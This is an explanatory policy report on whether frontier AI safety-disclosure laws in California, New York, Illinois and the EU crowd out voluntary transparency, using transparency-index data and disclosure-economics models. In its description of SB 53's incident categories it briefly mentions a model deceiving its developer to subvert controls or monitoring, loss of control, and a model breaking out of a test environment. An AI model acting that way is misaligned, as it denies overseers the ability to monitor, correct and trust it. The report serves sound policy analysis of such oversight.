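# Would mandated safety disclosure by frontier AI developers crowd out voluntary transparency?

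## What must frontier AI developers disclose, and what would crowding out look like?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of these models comes from documents the companies write themselves. A safety framework sets out how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a new model and reports its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Companies began publishing both kinds of document voluntarily.

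Since 2025 California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned part of this practice into a legal duty. Disclosure is mandatory when a law requires a company to publish information or file it with a regulator, and voluntary when a company publishes information that no law requires. The laws set a minimum that every company in their scope must meet. The worry is that companies that used to publish more might settle at the minimum once it counts as enough. A fall in voluntary disclosure caused by a mandate is called crowding out.

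Such a fall would defeat much of the purpose of these laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the California law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. If companies responded by publishing less overall, lawmakers would have less public evidence to use, despite the legal duty to disclose.

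### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, annual outside audits and duties before training begins, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Several states made a similar shift from liability toward transparency after the veto, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

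SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

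The central document is the frontier AI framework, which every large frontier developer must publish on its website and follow. It has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the handling of risk from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify which tests a company should run. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a duty on developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". A company can therefore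 comply with a thin framework, and it takes on more legal obligations if it writes a demanding one.

The transparency report comes with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and it too is public. Every frontier developer owes seven basic items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output
- the intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

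These items contain little information about danger. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the duty. Because the law requires only summaries, the detailed results and methods in a long system card remain voluntary. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to third parties for use, so a model used solely inside the company needs no transparency report.

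The California Legislature wrote that a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice beyond this minimum, and it attached no reward or penalty to that encouragement.

Critical safety incidents go to the state. The law lists four types of event:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
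- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A developer must report such an event to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The statute places this duty on all frontier developers, though Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe it as falling on large developers. They also point out that the threshold for reporting is high. A model that breaks out of a test environment and injures nobody would usually fall below it, unless the model also deceived its developer as described in the fourth type. A company that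 publishes an account of a lesser incident like this does so voluntarily.

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot request them. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly public report containing anonymized and aggregated information from them.

Confidentiality goes further for models that a company uses internally. A large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. These summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, and the office's yearly report has to cover only incidents. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement. The California Assembly Committee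 on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among the concessions to opponents, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The public can still read how a company says it assesses internal-use risk, because the framework must cover that, but only the state receives the findings. A company that publishes a risk report on its internal models therefore does more than the law requires.

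Whistleblower protection gives the state a second source of information. A frontier developer may not silence or punish employees responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with power to act. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. Employees' reports under these protections are exempt from public-records requests. The protections support disclosure indirectly, because an employee who knows that a published assessment omits a serious finding has a protected way to report it.

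Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large frontier developers, for failing to publish or transmit a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement or breaking their own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and far less for the largest companies. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether voluntary or required. This may make companies less candid, though the law exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

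### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version was harsher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

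Much of the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats SB 53 word for word, but a few differences matter for disclosure. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while a California framework need only describe how the company "approaches" it. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. It left out the whistleblower section and the sentence encouraging companies to exceed the minimum. It also gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to consider further reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so the state can raise its minimum requirements without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, and the legislature must act on them. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*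 (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes stricter rules that Newsom proposed in November 2026, which would also require the legislature to act.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the requirements for the framework, the transparency report and the confidential filings, and requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as a first among the states. The auditor sees unredacted material and checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework and transparency section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a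 redacted copy. The California and New York laws do not require companies to publish such a document.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and regulators can designate models below it case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company that signs must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act. The company must publish summaries only if, and to the extent that, they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, the EU's term for severe large-scale risks from the most capable models.

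| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Framework | Public | Public | Public | Regulator; public summary where necessary |
| Report on a new model | Public | Public | Public | Regulator; public summary where necessary |
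| Incident reports | State only, 15 days | State only, 72 hours | State only, 72 hours | Regulators only; deadline depends on the harm |
| Internal-use risk summaries | State only | State only | State only | No separate document |
| Yearly compliance audit | None | None | Summary and redacted report public | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher |

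New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts. The statement contains no information about safety. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, finds that they share a focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey favors starting with mandated transparency because detailed rules would fall behind such a fast-moving technology. Politics also favored this approach. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, proposals that mirrored industry practice became law while more ambitious ones stalled. This affects any attempt to measure crowding out, because a law modeled on what companies already publish will reclassify much of their voluntary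 disclosure as mandatory on the day it takes effect.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

If a researcher counts fewer voluntary disclosures a year after a disclosure law takes effect than before it, the drop could have several quite different explanations.

Disclosure beyond the legal minimum may actually fall. Suppose a company used to publish the full results of its tests for deceptive behavior, which no law requires. If it stops publishing them and nothing replaces them, readers lose information. This is crowding out in the strict sense if the mandate caused the loss.

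Relabeling changes a document's legal status but not its content. If a company published a framework voluntarily in 2025 and keeps the same text online in 2026, that framework is now mandatory. Lawmakers in California and New York expected this. They wrote in the findings of SB 53 and the RAISE amendment that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, and that the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting by some. Readers lose nothing through relabeling and may gain some assurance. Before 2026 a company could withdraw its framework or quietly ignore it, but under SB 53 a large frontier developer risks a penalty for doing either.

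Dilution makes documents vaguer without reducing their number, and perhaps without shortening them. For example, a company whose system card once gave the score on a biological-weapons test, the method and the threshold might now report only that it assessed biological risk and found it acceptable. SB 53 leaves room for this because it requires summaries without specifying how much they must contain. Dilution is also harder to spot than redaction, because a company generally has to describe and justify what it redacts but doesn't have to explain what it never wrote. To find dilution, readers have to compare successive documents from the same company for numbers, thresholds, methods and named evaluators. Even then, they may disagree about whether a document has been diluted, since a shorter document is sometimes clearer.

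Spillover is the mandate's effect on companies outside it. SB 53 requires nothing of a developer below the computing threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example in October 2025, when its latest models were below that threshold. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must disclose the seven basic items but no risk summaries. Such companies might publish more, copying the format that the law has made standard, or publish less, concluding that only the largest companies need to report on safety. Both effects can occur at once in different companies. Spillover also complicates research on the companies that the law does cover. The obvious way to isolate a mandate's effect is to compare covered companies with uncovered ones, but if the law also changes how uncovered companies behave, the difference between the groups no longer measures its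 effect.

### An example with ten items

Take an invented company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. Before any law, it published ten items by choice:

1. its safety framework
2. a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments
3. the results of those assessments
4. the role of outside evaluators
5. the model's intended uses
6. restrictions on use
7. the full methods of its dangerous-capability tests
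8. the results of its tests for deceptive behavior
9. an account of minor incidents during testing
10. an assessment of risk from its internal use of models

A simplified law then requires the first six items, plus two that the company had never published: a justification for each change to the framework, and a statement of the other steps the company took to follow the framework.

| | Required items | Voluntary items | Total the public sees |
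|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After: the company keeps everything | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| After: it drops one voluntary item | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| After: it drops all four | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the company keeps disclosing everything, its voluntary disclosure falls from ten items to four, a drop of 60 percent, but only because the other six are now mandatory. The public sees two more items than before. If the company drops one voluntary item, some crowding out has occurred, but the public still sees more than before. The total falls below ten only if the company drops more than two.

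Two sums keep the effects apart:

- Change in voluntary items = newly volunteered − relabeled − dropped
- Change in what the public sees = newly required + newly volunteered − dropped

Disclosures that a law changes from voluntary to mandatory enter the first sum but cancel out of the second. A study that counts only voluntary disclosures will therefore find a fall after almost any law that codifies existing practice, regardless of whether readers have more or less information.

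This count gives every item the same weight, although the results of tests for deceptive behavior are far more informative than a statement of procedural steps. If a company dropped the test results and added the statement, its total would stay the same but the public would be worse informed. The count also doesn't measure dilution. If the company keeps all twelve items but reduces five of them to general assurances, the total is still twelve, even though only seven contain specific information.

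Because some filings are confidential, a fair count has to separate disclosure to the public from disclosure to the state. Suppose the dropped item is number ten, the assessment of risk from internal use, and the company now sends a summary of it to the Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing it. Mandatory disclosure has grown, because filing with a regulator counts as disclosure. The state may even learn more than it would have from the company's website, since a company may be franker in a confidential document. But outside researchers can no longer check the reasoning, rival companies cannot learn from it, and the public has to rely on officials to notice a weak assessment. For anyone outside government, disclosure has shrunk, even though the company still reports to somebody on every subject it covered before.

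A fall in public disclosure does not show that the law caused it. Competition, secrecy about new methods or the cost of writing long reports could lead a company to publish less in any year. Testing for crowding out means comparing what the company published with what it would have published without the mandate, which depends on how voluntary disclosure was already changing before the laws took effect.

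## Was voluntary transparency growing or shrinking before the laws took effect?

Voluntary transparency grew by one measure and shrank by others. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the number of companies with a safety framework rose from two to at least twelve. But after 2024 several of the largest developers disclosed less about their models, and some published safety documents for major models late or not at all.

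### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), these three documents inspired the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish a framework explaining how they would do this.

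No authority could enforce the pledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework. Many of the others were slow to publish theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found in November 2025 that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year. The number of frameworks was therefore still rising when California passed SB 53.

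### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main year-on-year measure of what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published it three times. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on. Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough about itself or its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. Much of the index therefore covers matters that SB 53 does not address.

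For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers marked every indicator independently and then settled their differences, which affected 138 of 1,300 marks. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose more. Scores rose by almost ten points on average at this stage, so a company's final score partly reflects how much effort it put into responding.

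The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
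| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | −17 |

### Why the 17-point fall is misleading

The first problem, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that the set of companies scored changed. The average score fell by seventeen points overall, but by six among the nine companies that stayed in the index. Most of the remaining fall came from the change in companies. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

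The researchers also changed the indicators in 2025, keeping only nine the same, adapting 36 from earlier ones and adding 55. Several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for in the later stages of training. A company could therefore lose points even if it disclosed the same information as in 2024. A few changes made the index easier. One indicator, for example, covered only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

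Much of the 21-point rise to the 2024 peak came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for information that was already public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports addressing each one, and the fourteen companies that did so published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 only 30 percent of contacted companies agreed to write a report, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports for six companies themselves, including Anthropic and Mistral, and those six scored about half as much on average as the companies that wrote their own. The refusals are themselves a decline in voluntary disclosure, although some companies may have objected only to the work involved, and one told the researchers that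 its team was too busy.

Some of the decline remains after all these corrections. Wan and colleagues found that, even on indicators that had not changed, companies withheld information they had disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI no longer named its provider of computing power, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still disclosed the type of chips it used, but no longer the number. Other omissions were more directly related to safety. Meta had listed the categories of harmful behavior it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for its o3 model contained much less about how the company enforces its usage rules than the card for GPT-4 had.

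Stanford had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 edition and cites the 17-point drop as evidence that companies have not improved. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36, then 54, then 43. Their final average was higher than their first despite the stricter indicators, but only because AI21 Labs and Amazon made large gains.

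### Large developers in the middle of the table

Five of the companies in the index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues infer that these companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little reason to be highly transparent.

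The earlier scores fit that inference. In 2023 the same five companies scored between 12 and 54. Amazon then rose from the bottom while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top, and the group's average went from 38 to 50 and back to 38. But large companies with the same rivals and the same copyright lawsuits might converge even if they don't care about rankings. DeepSeek, which is not a Forum member, scored 32. Similar totals can also hide different choices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70. Wan and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, and they know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

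Companies with a reason to seek high scores could get them. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products and so have more use for detailed documentation than ordinary consumers do.

The five Forum members differed much more on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60 percent of the points for disclosing risks and 80 percent of those for safeguards built into the model. Google earned 20 and 40 percent respectively, and Meta earned 20 percent and zero. Only four of the thirteen companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results with the model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the same weakness in model cards generally. More than 90 percent of the 100 it examined covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer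 than half. The detailed safety disclosure that a mandate might crowd out was therefore concentrated in a few companies, and a policy change at one or two of them could matter more than any industry average.

### Late and missing safety reports in 2025

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it presented as its most capable model, without a model card. Anyone could use it for free. According to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against rapid AI development, a Google manager said the company considered the release "experimental". Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google had broken promises it made to the US government in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Google called that claim inaccurate. The model card that appeared some weeks later was six pages long, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert described its safety information as "meager".

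In August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its pledge. Google replied that it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But the institute received access only after the March release, according to the TIME article *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The dispute was largely about whether a free public preview counts as a release. Google's position allowed it to put a model into wide use before documenting it.

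Other companies also published less than expected. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card, although its own framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. These cases show that voluntary commitments could fail at large companies, but not how often. In the same year, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 with sections on biological risk, deception and testing by several outside organizations. It had the most extensive safety evaluations of the five developers' recent documents that *AI Transparency Atlas* compared.

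### What the frameworks contained

The growing number of frameworks would mean little if they committed companies to almost nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve that companies had published after Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

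These scores use a demanding standard, and the researchers concede that low marks may be natural in such a new field. The assessment also covers only what the frameworks promise, so a company with good practices and a short document scores badly. But a framework that combined the best provision any company had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could have tripled the median by copying one another. Most instead left themselves discretion over important decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" even for pausing development.

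Companies tended to loosen their existing commitments when they revised their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next. In six revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI completed before January 2026, 113 changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent place. Another 32 strengthened a commitment, and 52 added a new one. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the list of changes did not mention this. A language model did much of the coding and no second person repeated it independently, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall direction of change.

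### Could the coming laws have caused the decline?

Companies had time to prepare for the laws. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 circulated a draft report in March 2025, and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed disclosure requirements that June. If developers expected lawmakers to turn common practice into law, they had a reason to volunteer less information, to avoid raising the future legal minimum. They also had a reason to make their own frameworks vaguer in advance if they expected penalties for breaking them.

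xAI's framework shows how hard such a motive is to prove. A draft from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version in August did not. SB 53 was then weeks from passage, which fits anticipation. But Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills, so xAI had a reason to drop them even if no law had been coming.

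Most of the evidence in the index suggests that companies withdrew information for reasons other than the coming laws. If the laws had been the cause, companies should have cut back most on the subjects the laws would cover, such as risk thresholds and safety commitments. But many of the clearest withdrawals concerned training data and computing power, which SB 53 does not require companies to disclose. Wan and colleagues attribute silence on those subjects to copyright lawsuits and competition, and Google told them that exact computing figures could help rivals work out its methods. Training data is a partial exception, because the EU Act requires a public summary of it and a company might have waited for the official template before publishing anything.

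Wan and colleagues also believe that the EU's Code of Practice had not yet affected how much companies disclosed, since it appeared midway through their work. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the code, so this judgment is not fully independent, but the dates support it. The researchers assessed models current in May 2025 and collected companies' responses by September, the month SB 53 became law. Where they did see the code's influence, it added content, as when Google's framework began to cover harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the code.

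Dated copies of every framework and system card would be better evidence. If companies were anticipating the laws, they should have removed specific commitments soon after a bill advanced, and developers expecting to be covered should have removed more than those expecting to be exempt. Internal emails or testimony from employees could reveal the motive directly, which an annual index with changing questions cannot do.

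The uncertainty affects the choice of baseline. Researchers who compare 2026 with the 2024 peak would attribute a decline to the laws even though it began before them. If they start in late 2025 instead, they would miss any disclosures that companies had already withdrawn because they expected the laws. Tracking the same disclosures at the same companies from 2023 onward would reduce both errors.

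## What does economic theory predict when a mandate is added to voluntary disclosure?

How a mandate affects voluntary disclosure depends on why companies were already disclosing. Economists have studied this since about 1980, mostly with models of a company that wants investors or customers to think well of it. In the simplest model, a mandate makes no difference because companies disclose everything anyway. When disclosure is costly, mandatory and voluntary disclosure are usually substitutes, so requiring more disclosure reduces what companies volunteer. Under some other assumptions they are complements, so requiring more increases what companies volunteer.

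### Unraveling

Suppose a seller has counted the apples in a box. Buyers know this, but they can see only that the box holds between zero and 100. The seller may stay silent or describe the contents vaguely, but may not lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses this example to show that the seller ends up revealing the exact number. A label promising at least six apples must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. Buyers therefore assume the worst that fits the label and treat an unlabeled box as empty. This holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyer again and so has the most to gain from misleading people.

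Economists call it unraveling when disclosure by the better companies leads the others to disclose too. Suppose a company's quality, such as how well a developer manages severe risks, lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Readers value each company at their best estimate of its quality. If only companies above 90 disclosed, readers would value the silent ones at 45, the average of those left. Every company between 45 and 90 would then gain by disclosing. The silent average would then drop to 22.5, and companies above that level would disclose too. This continues until only a company at the very bottom has no reason to disclose.

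Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds many pieces of data and may conceal any of them. Milgrom also pointed out that the result rests on a strong assumption, that the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. This amounts to verifying the claim "I have reported everything I know."

Grossman considered only truthful statements in order to find out what a duty to disclose adds to a law against lying, and in his model the duty adds nothing. But most companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index published no risk evaluation with their models, so at least one of the theory's conditions must fail for AI developers.

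### Why some companies stay silent

The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a fixed cost of disclosing is enough to stop the unraveling. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course slides, that the cost may come from producing and checking the information or from its value to competitors.

Suppose disclosure costs the company in our example 10 points. Companies above some threshold T disclose, and those below it stay silent. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way. If it discloses, it is worth T − 10. If it stays silent, readers value it at the average of all silent companies, which is T/2. So:

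T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20

Companies with quality between 0 and 20 stay silent, and readers value them at 10. The other 80 percent disclose. A company at 15 could prove its quality, but after paying the cost of disclosure it would be left with 5, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent.

Readers' remaining uncertainty can be measured by variance, the average squared gap between a company's true quality and the readers' estimate. When every value in a range is equally likely, the variance is the width of the range squared, divided by 12. With no disclosure, it would be 100²/12, or 833. With voluntary disclosure, readers know the exact quality of 80 percent of companies and face a variance of 20²/12, or 33.3, for the other 20 percent. The expected remaining variance is 20 percent of 33.3, or 6.7.

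In this example the silent range is always twice as wide as the cost, wherever it starts, so the share of companies that stay silent depends on how large the cost is compared with the range of values readers consider possible. This fits two of Verrecchia's results, restated in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001), that the threshold rises with the cost and falls as the company's information becomes more precise. A crude safety test might support only estimates between 30 and 70. Half of the companies, those with estimates up to 50, would then stay silent, compared with a fifth if the test were precise enough to support the full range.

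Companies may stay silent even when disclosure is free. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) examines why managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not future earnings. One explanation is that investors may not know whether a manager has the information, and a manager without it cannot prove they lack it.

Suppose again that quality ranges from 0 to 100 and disclosure costs nothing, but a quarter of companies have never tested their quality. Tested companies that scored below 33.3 now stay silent, because readers can't tell them apart from untested ones. They make up a third of the tested companies, or another quarter of the total. Half of the silent companies are untested, with an average quality of 50, and half are hiding results that average 16.7. Readers therefore expect a silent company's quality to be 33.3, exactly the threshold, so no company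 wants to switch between silence and disclosure.

Smith suggests how to tell whether a company stays silent because disclosure is costly or because outsiders cannot be sure it has anything to disclose. A company that redacts a contract it has signed plainly has the information, so a cost must explain its silence. Uncertainty is more plausible for clinical trials, which produce results at times outsiders cannot predict. Both explanations apply to AI developers. Readers can presume that results exist when a company's framework commits it to a particular test, but they have no such grounds for research it never promised to do.

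### A law that reveals a little

This example goes back to the version in which every company knows its quality and disclosure costs 10, but adds a law that requires each company to reveal whether its quality is below or above 50, and nothing more. In the example, complying costs nothing extra.

For companies in the lower half nothing changes, and those between 0 and 20 stay silent as before. In the upper half, readers now know that a silent company has a quality of at least 50. The average of silent companies there is (50 + T)/2, so the threshold solves:

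T − 10 = (50 + T)/2, which gives T = 70

Companies between 50 and 70 now stay silent as well, and readers value them at 60. Voluntary disclosure falls from 80 to 60 percent. Twice as many companies are silent, so the expected remaining variance doubles to 40 percent of 33.3, or 13.3. Readers therefore know less than before, even though the law has added a true fact about every company.

Before the law, for example, a company at 55 paid 10 to prove its quality and ended up with 45, because readers would have taken its silence as a sign of quality below 20. After the law, it does better by staying silent, because readers then value it at 60. Similarly, an AI developer might gain less from publishing the full results of its risk assessments once a required summary has shown that it is not among the careless.

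Companies as a group benefit from the partial mandate. Their average valuation is 50 with or without it, but their average spending on disclosure falls from 8 points to 6. An industry could therefore welcome a partial mandate for the savings alone.

Requiring more detail can leave readers less informed at first, before it leaves them better informed. If the law sorted companies into five equal bands, no company would volunteer anything, because even the best in each band would be only 10 points above the band's average and would have to pay 10 to prove it. The remaining variance would be 33.3, compared with 6.7 without a law. With twelve bands, companies would still volunteer nothing, but the required information alone would reduce the variance to 5.8.

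A mandate's effect depends as much on how many companies already disclosed as on how much detail it requires. If disclosure cost more than 50 points, no company would volunteer anything with or without the law, and a mandate revealing only which half of the range a company falls in would cut the variance from 833 to 208. In this example, the two-band law helps readers when disclosure costs more than about 31.5 points, that is, when fewer than 37 percent of companies disclosed before the law. The exact figure depends on the uniform range, but in general a vague mandate does the most harm where voluntary disclosure was already common.

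The prediction changes if tested companies can stay silent because readers don't know who has run the test. Suppose an outside inspection reveals whether each company is in the upper or lower half of the scale, while a quarter of the companies in each half remain untested. The disclosure thresholds become 16.7 and 66.7, a third of the way up each half, and the share of companies that disclose stays at 50 percent. If a law instead required companies to state truthfully whether they ran the test, tested companies could no longer pass as untested. All of them would then disclose, raising the share to 75 percent.

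### The mandate's effect on cost

The example so far assumes that the law leaves the cost of voluntary disclosure at 10, but a real law could change that cost. Requiring a company to run and document risk assessments could lower it, because the company would already have paid much of the cost of producing the information. Exposing voluntary statements to penalties, as SB 53 does for false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, could raise it.

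If the law cuts the cost to 5, the silent range in each half shrinks to 10 points. A fifth of companies are silent, as before the law, but readers can place each one in a 10-point range instead of a 20-point range. If the cost rises to 15, the silent range in each half grows to 30 points and most companies are silent.

| | Silent companies | Voluntary disclosure | Expected remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
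| No law, cost 10 | 0–20 | 80% | 20% × 33.3 = 6.7 |
| Law, cost 10 | 0–20 and 50–70 | 60% | 40% × 33.3 = 13.3 |
| Law, cost 5 | 0–10 and 50–60 | 80% | 20% × 8.3 = 1.7 |
| Law, cost 15 | 0–30 and 50–80 | 40% | 60% × 75 = 45 |

A law that cuts the cost from 10 to 5 leaves one-eighth as much variance as a law that keeps the cost at 10, and a law that raises it to 15 leaves more than three times as much. All three laws require the same information, so whether a law succeeds depends on how it changes the cost.

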